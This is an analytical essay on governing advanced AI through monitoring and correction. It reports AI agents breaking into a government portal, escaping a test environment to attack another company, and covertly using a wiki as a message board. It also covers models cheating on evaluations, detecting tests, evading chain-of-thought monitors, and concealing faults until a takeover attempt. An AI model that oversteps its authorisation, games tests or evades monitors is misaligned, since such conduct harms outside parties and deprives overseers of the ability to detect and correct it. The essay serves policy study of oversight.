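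## Can advanced AI be governed by watching and correcting?

Companies and governments already oversee advanced AI largely by feedback. They test a system, watch what it does, and restrict it when something goes wrong. In 2026 this did not stop AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) from repeatedly going beyond what their developers had authorised. The best-documented cases involve agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June, one broke into an Australian government website. In July, a group of them escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

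The oversight of such agents has the same parts as a thermostat.

| Part of the loop | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Target | Agents do their tasks without going beyond what the developer authorised |
| Sensor | Tests before release, automatic monitors during training and use, reports of incidents |
| Comparison | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, and staff who decide whether an alarm is false |
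| Action | Pausing training, limiting who can use a model, withholding it, fining the developer |
| Disturbance | An unexpected ability in a new model, or a mistake in setting up a test |
| Delay | Anything from half an hour to several months |

A threshold can trigger a correction before a model does harm. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale for cyberattack abilities. It then began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

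*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to work out what people would lose if they lost control to AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes a working cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, but people must also be able to change their goals, have enough responses for whatever gets in the way (Ashby's requisite variety), and rely on helpers whose goals fit their own. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, a regulator with excellent monitors may still intervene too late.

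On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the judges can no longer do their job, even though no AI system is running the court. This is a useful correction to the idea that only a hostile superintelligence could cause a loss of control. But the definition is so broad that it includes losses that have long been possible, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. It is more useful for locating a failure than for judging how likely a catastrophic one is.

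### Corrections that worked

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security requirements were very costly and delayed research, so the company made corrections even when they set back its own work.

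Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. Its new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for people who know little, because they can stop an agent without understanding what it is doing. But the alert and the check can together take an hour, which is long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 360 actions, and for a thousand such agents to take 360,000.

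In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

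OpenAI also abandoned the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This was ordinary feedback for OpenAI, which saw a problem and acted on it, but it was closer to anticipatory control for the public, because the correction came before the model reached them.

Some evidence suggests that such corrections change how models behave. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in released products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

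That is a large improvement, but OpenAI both wrote the test and trained the model. Even if a model oversteps in none of 300 attempts, its true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such tasks. A good result for one model also doesn't guarantee the same for the next. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they can't simply keep a good setting once they find it, as the householder with the numbered dial could.

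In another case, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model began to act in ways they had not intended. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company's description of its response. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. In a replay of a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay shows that OpenAI had learned from those cases, but it is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of misbehaviour.

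### Eighty-three days

The Australian case shows how long it can take to notice and correct a problem when nobody is watching the right place. While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time; in the United States it was still 18 June when the agent got in.

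| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

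The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the delay could have been just as long if the harm had been serious. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and at a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

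Kwon said OpenAI delayed notifying Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but told the hearing that the company had learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information. Chinese grain planners faced a similar choice between speed and accuracy in 1959.

Governments often try to shorten such delays with reporting deadlines. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A similar rule in Australia would have required OpenAI to send its email by about 17 August. That would have saved 24 of the 83 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the breach. A deadline that starts with awareness also gives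 companies less reason to look hard for breaches.

OpenAI's own deadlines have a different gap, with no fixed timetable for complex cases. In September it announced a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their instructions or intended goals. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases include those where it may have to notify somebody outside the company, and the Medicare breach could easily have counted as one.

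Still, the feedback loop has become faster. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The company is searching old records for incidents it missed, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations. The Australian government will take longer to make its own corrections. It has been considering mandatory reporting and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

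### What grows during the delay

A slow response matters more when the next system is much more capable than the one that caused the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a common measure of AI agents called the time horizon. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a person would need. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every four months on METR's original chart. METR updated the chart in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing The Information.

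If a quantity doubles every T months and a response takes R months, the quantity will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/T) by the time the response is complete. The table shows how much this factor depends on T.

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 12-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times | 102 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
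| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |

If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four months, a regulator who takes a year to write a rule will apply it to agents that can handle tasks eight times as long as when the drafting began. The danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. An agent that can work on a spreadsheet for a week may be no more dangerous than one that can work for a day, while a small gain in ability may be enough for an agent to get past a particular safeguard.

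The measured trend also depends on the kind of task, and progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He points out that, inside OpenAI, the length of task its agents completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This is a good reason to doubt the larger numbers in the table, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent can usually check whether it has broken in.

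The trend could also speed up. METR investigated how much Anthropic gains from using its own AI systems in research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's report estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Overseers' tools improve too, and OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work. If monitors improve as quickly as the agents they watch, a year's delay may not widen the gap. The table is therefore most relevant to rules and institutions that people have to change by hand. If a ministry needs a year to act and wants its rule in place before agents reach a certain level, it has to start when they are at an eighth of that level, or at a tenth if their level doubles every 3.6 months.

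### More actions than people can check

OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data. A person reading day and night would need about 60 million years to get through that much plain text. The company instead searches with AI models running on around 7,000 dedicated processors, which costs more than $500,000 a day.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to this problem. They argue that supervision of agents works only if

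(variety the supervisors can handle) × (amplification by their tools) ≥ (variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak)

Suppose ten reviewers can each judge 30 actions an hour, and a company's AI agents take 60,000 actions an hour. The monitoring tools can then send reviewers only one action in 200. If six of the 60,000 actions are harmful and the tools catch five of them, the reviewers still have to dismiss 59 false alarms for every harmful action they see, and they may start to dismiss alarms without looking. If the company doubles the number of agents, it has to hire ten more reviewers or have the tools send only one action in 400.

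The condition is hard to apply because counting actions doesn't measure their variety. One unusual request may need a response that nobody has prepared, even if a million routine requests need only one kind. Telukunta and colleagues report that 82 percent of documented failures of agents in business use involved more than one scale, where a scale might be a single agent, a group of interacting agents, or the people supervising them. But they based that figure on their own classification of public reports.

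Pausing is valuable partly because the same response stops a break-in, a fraud and a mistake that nobody has a name for. But it also stops useful work, and it can't recall a file that an agent has already sent. A developer that pauses too often will look for a narrower response, which requires understanding more about what went wrong.

More monitoring has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch. A company racing its rivals may be tempted to monitor less to save some of that computing power. People who rely on AI for long enough can also lose the ability to judge alarms for themselves, which Chin and colleagues count as one way AI reduces the variety of human responses.

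### Tests that a model can recognise

Feedback control can also fail when measurements are unreliable. METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, meaning attempts to exploit flaws in the test or use methods the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

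Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves five honestly, appears to solve three more by cheating, and fails at two. Its success rate is 50 percent if the evaluators count cheating as failure, 80 percent if they accept the results, and 71 percent if they leave out those three tasks. Each choice is reasonable. The 50 percent figure shows what the model achieved by following the rules, while the 80 percent figure may be closer to what it could achieve for somebody who doesn't care about rules. A regulator with a threshold at 60 percent would have to decide which success rate it meant.

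A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported in its documentation that the model showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers or acts. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future versions will always detect tests unless OpenAI changes course. More signs of detection in one model are not enough to establish that, but tests would become less reliable even if models detected only some of them.

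Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 4 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the overseers will measure 2 percent. If the next version recognises nine tests out of ten, they will measure 0.4 percent. They may conclude that their corrections have worked, although the agent still oversteps in 4 percent of real tasks. This is more dangerous than Goodhart's law usually is in a hospital, because retraining the model until the measured rate falls could reward it for recognising tests.

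Making tests more realistic should help, but it carries its own risks, because testing an agent's ability to attack computers can itself lead to an attack. OpenAI has described two incidents that began in evaluations by outside organisations. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they would work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. In the other, a testing company had meant to isolate its agents but made a mistake in the setup.

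These difficulties may grow as models become more capable. According to the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

### Companies that report on themselves

In most of the 2026 cases, OpenAI ran the agents, detected the error, judged its severity and chose the correction. This works fairly well when the company and the public would count the same things as errors, but they don't always agree. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI regarded the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident that had harmed somebody else, but it regarded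 the wiki episode as a research finding, which the wiki's owners might have disputed.

Outside investigators have provided a second check, usually on the company's terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these limits are reasonable, because a full account of a security flaw can help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a company removed a sentence for that reason or because it was embarrassing.

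Outside reviewers can find problems in AI companies' systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), which leaves the feedback loop incomplete.

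Even a threshold a company writes for itself can be open to dispute. Anthropic's safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on Anthropic and thought the company had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed the report's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check her reading.

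A government that punishes every disclosure may make companies less willing to look for breaches. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia had not noticed, then had to apologise at a public hearing while officials considered whether it had broken the law. Argyris would have expected other companies to conclude that it is safer not to look. Mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, reduces that incentive only if somebody can catch a company that stays silent. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. Australia cannot verify that claim unless officials or independent investigators can examine the transcripts.

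## Which parts of AI oversight must work before anything goes wrong?

OpenAI could correct its agents in 2026 because somebody eventually noticed what they had done and the damage was small enough to repair. People might neither notice what a more capable system had done nor be able to repair the damage. Engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) says he thinks people will probably survive AI if this method works for it, so he wants AI safety researchers to concentrate on the ways the method could fail.

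### Correction that hides the fault

One of his examples is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. The easiest way to do this is to stop the program from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in much the same way. People judge whether an AI system's behaviour looks good, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more common. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. A system doesn't have to be clever to do this, because training rewards whatever people mistake for success.

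Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and its judges can recognise 80 of them. If training removes 76 of those 80, the model makes far fewer mistakes, but the judges can't recognise 20 of the 24 kinds that remain. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a method that fixes some problems and hides others may still be good enough, depending on how hard the task is. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add little by helping.

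Tests can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to look for it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it would also make a bomb. Leaded petrol was a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test could have revealed what decades of exposure to lead would do to people.

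### The first critical try

Even an obvious fault may appear too late to correct. If an AI system seized control from the people who run it, they would learn at once what was wrong with it but could no longer retrain it. People who fear such a takeover say developers have to get the "first critical try" right, meaning the first time they run a system that could take over.

Developers can learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. But a system that would take over if it could has no reason to try while it is too weak to succeed, so the weaker version may behave well. Developers would then have to predict how the stronger version will behave from one that never had a chance to take over.

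Physicists faced a similar problem before the first atomic test in 1945, when they had to work out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. So people can sometimes get a first try right by calculation, but they can also be badly wrong, even with well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do.

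### Starting where mistakes are cheap

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI won't spread this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

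They cite self-driving cars as evidence that this process rewards caution. Waymo expanded conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Three companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company.

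Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies have had less reason to make them safer. Gradual deployment therefore works best for harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace.

The paperclip robot's incompetence also reveals its fault, but a system that behaves well only when it detects that people are watching would pass the same trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to detect deception. They also want defences outside the model, such as email filters, which can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

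### What the dispute turns on

The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about what the results mean. Suppose half of all new models have a dangerous fault, and each test has a one in five chance of exposing it. A model that passes 20 tests has only about a 1 percent chance of being faulty. But if one faulty model in ten detects every test and hides its fault, the chance after 20 clean tests is about 10 percent, and it never falls below 9 percent, however many tests developers add. Research could help to show whether such models are common and whether developers can catch them by examining their internals.

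Another disagreement is about speed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but said the adoption rate was worth watching. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that escapes from its developer.

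Layers of defence have to fail independently. If three layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same AI model to report suspicious behaviour, and it misses 2 percent of cases, all three fail together at least 20 times as often. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) finds a similar weakness in proposals to give political authority to a superintelligence. Holding it to account, contesting its decisions and shutting it down would all depend on citizens understanding what it was doing.

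Max Harms, an AI researcher and novelist, tries to quantify the dispute in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He imagines a very careful team with a roughly human-level AI that it has trained to accept correction. He guesses there is a 25 percent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, a 50 percent chance that deception does, and a 70 percent chance that confusion about what the team should aim for does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 30 percent.

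A critic replied that training can reward the AI for appearing to search its own mind for schemes, but can't directly reward it for actually doing so. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers may be cheating, but if she passes many different tests under close supervision, at some point it is reasonable to believe she knows it. The critic thought people who rely on such indirect evidence usually fail to measure what they think they are measuring.

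Harms presents his figures as thinking aloud, and he agrees with Wentworth that the project would probably fail. They disagree about whether anyone can know that it will fail. This disagreement hardly matters to a government deciding whether to allow the project, because even an 11 percent chance of success is far too low.

### Preparing for surprises

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict AI in advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and say that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw. But they also want early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which have to exist before they are needed. *Radical Optionality*, which takes the prospect of transformative AI within ten years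 seriously, similarly argues that governments need years to build this capacity, so they have to start before the technology arrives.

So the two sides agree on much of what to do now but disagree about restricting powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour competition and openly available models, because one flaw in a model that everybody uses could affect everybody. They admit that this policy might make a superintelligence harder to control. According to a summary by the blogger Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary interventions restrict people, including those who wouldn't be responsible, because of harm that hasn't happened. This is a serious objection to requiring a licence for everyone who trains a model, but a weaker one to making a company show that its own agents can't attack strangers.

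### Control and oversight

People often discuss AI oversight without saying whether they mean preventing failures or detecting them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use. They use "oversight" for management and policy, and for anything that happens afterwards. An automatic feedback loop counts as control if somebody builds it in before the system runs.

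| Safeguard | Kind | When it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an agent's access to the internet | Control | Before and during use | Somebody setting the limit correctly |
| Staff who can stop an agent | Control | During use | Noticing and reacting before the harm occurs |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Oversight | Before release | Somebody fixing what the testers find |
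| Reviewing records and reporting incidents | Oversight | Afterwards | A company that looks for failures and admits them |
| Liability for damage | Oversight | Afterwards, though the threat may deter carelessness | Tracing the harm to the company |

Preventive oversight achieves nothing without control. If red-teamers discover that an agent attacks other companies' computers, somebody still has to retrain it or disconnect it. Incident reports depend on companies' honesty, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that serious incidents could go unreported even under European law.

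Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure of supervision. If a company monitors 90 percent of its agents' actions, recognises 80 percent of the harmful ones it monitors, and can undo 70 percent of the damage they cause, it repairs about half of the total damage. If nobody can undo the damage, the result is zero, however good the monitors are. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment it catches a day late, but a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose. Where harm is irreversible, people need control that acts before the harm occurs, and oversight only helps them improve that control for the next case.

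Control also has limits. Engineers can set safe bounds for a fuel pump because they know how it works and what it will have to do. A general-purpose agent may meet situations that nobody anticipated. A person assigned to approve its actions may approve all of them if they come too fast or she doesn't understand them. Manheim and Homewood advise against relying on either control or oversight for many future autonomous systems whose dangers nobody can list in advance. A developer that can't make such a system safe can still decide not to build or release it.

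### Safety cases and thresholds

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Work on a system usually continues until somebody finds a problem, but if a regulator requires a safety case, the work has to wait until somebody explains why it is safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for all of Britain's offshore platforms. Regulators could require AI developers to make such a case before training continues, as well as before release, because agents can do damage during training.

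Manheim and Homewood think developers should name each risk, the safeguard against it, the conditions in which the safeguard works, and how it could fail. They also want outside reviewers, since readers can't otherwise distinguish a serious safety argument from "safety-washing". Developers have to revise the argument when people start using the system differently. For example, a self-driving car that depends on a passenger to take over in heavy rain may no longer be safe once parents send it to collect their children from school.

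A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case missed the danger, and an official review found that they had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI company could likewise assume that a model is safe because it has behaved well for six months.

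Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities, let a company decide what to do before it has a profitable model waiting for release. But the threshold has to be low enough to allow for growth in the ability between tests and while the company responds. If a company tests its models every three months, needs two months to install safeguards, and the ability doubles every four months, it has to set the threshold at about 42 percent of the dangerous level. It may also be tempted to raise the threshold when a model gets close, unless somebody outside the company can stop it.

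### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could help enforce such commitments by working inside AI companies. An evaluator who sits among the engineers may hear that a monitor keeps failing or that nobody reads its alerts, which the company might leave out of a report. She may also learn to sense when something is wrong, even if she couldn't explain in writing how she knows. But she may come to share the engineers' assumptions, or hope that they will hire her.

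America's nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since the 1970s. It limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. But an independent inspector on site can still miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor. The Government Accountability Office later found that inspectors had known about signs of corrosion but not recognised their importance.

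Governments may also struggle to choose good evaluators. Wentworth points out that people who don't know a field have trouble telling good experts from bad ones, so they can't easily correct a poor choice. Governments could test evaluators by having engineers plant faults in a system and seeing who finds them, though this would only measure how well evaluators find faults that engineers already know how to make. If a company chooses its own evaluators, pays them and approves what they publish, even skilled ones may do little to restrain it.

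### Governing AI as a complex adaptive system

Evaluating AI systems one at a time can miss harm that several of them cause together. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, imagines a regulator that requires audits to prevent discrimination by hiring software. Firms respond by dividing each decision among several tools that look harmless on their own. Suppose women pass each of three tools at 90 percent of the men's rate, and auditors accept anything above 80 percent. Auditors would accept every tool, but women would get through all three at 73 percent of the men's rate.

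Paz wants regulators to ask how a rule will change people's behaviour, as well as how risky a system is. In this case, they would check who ends up getting hired. They would also anticipate firms' attempts to get around the rules, test new rules in simulations, and plan from the start how to revise or withdraw them.

In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), Paz draws similar lessons from engineering students who drop out. A teachers' strike can cause lasting harm if students who miss one course have to delay every course that depends on it. An official who looks only at each student's ability would overlook the timetable. Paz also insists that researchers separate what people knew when they acted from what they learned later, as Orphanides did with interest rates.

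*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on public health and climate policy instead, and recommends early intervention, adaptable institutions, and risk thresholds that trigger a response in time. Paz is more suspicious of thresholds because firms learn to stay just below them. Regulators could reduce that problem by applying a threshold to the final outcome, such as the share of women hired.

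Paz invented his hiring example, and he offers no data on how AI regulation has worked. The comparison with universities is also weakest for the most dangerous failures, because a university gets new results every term and can treat next year's students differently, while an AI regulator may not get another attempt. Simulations could help, but they require assumptions about how firms will adapt, which regulators often don't know. These proposals would mostly give regulators better feedback through broader measurements and rules that are easier to change. To prevent irreversible harm, regulators would still need something like a safety case.

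### When people's objections stop mattering

All these safeguards depend on people still being able to make companies and governments respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this power without any AI system rebelling. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, people will have less to withhold when they object.

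Chile's truck owners could threaten the government in 1972 because the country needed their trucks, but a government with self-driving trucks could ignore truck drivers. A government also loses less revenue from a strike when less of its tax comes from wages. If taxes on wages provide £60 of every £100 it raises, a strike that halves wages costs it £30. If AI companies pay most of the tax and only £10 comes from wages, the same strike costs it £5.

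Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. A company that replaces its staff with AI may have more money for lobbying, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has more reason to listen to it. The usual measures may not reveal the problem. Wentworth quotes an earlier warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. By the time people are sure they have lost their influence, they may have no way to regain it.

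Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and supervising it, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. If so, companies and governments will still need people. They consider the concentration of power a serious danger but think such social and political risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. Their view is reassuring only as long as people supervise AI better than other AI systems do.

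Another reply is that AI could give ordinary people more influence by providing expert help that mostly lobbyists can afford today. A voter could ask an assistant which parts of a 500-page bill would cost her money, and a patient could have one check her hospital's accounts. But better information helps them only if somebody has to listen to them and if the assistant serves their interests over its supplier's.

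Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work. Many such governments are autocratic. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when drillers found a large oil field off its coast in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that people can keep control over a new source of wealth if they already have strong institutions. But most Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can go on strike, so Norway's example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people.
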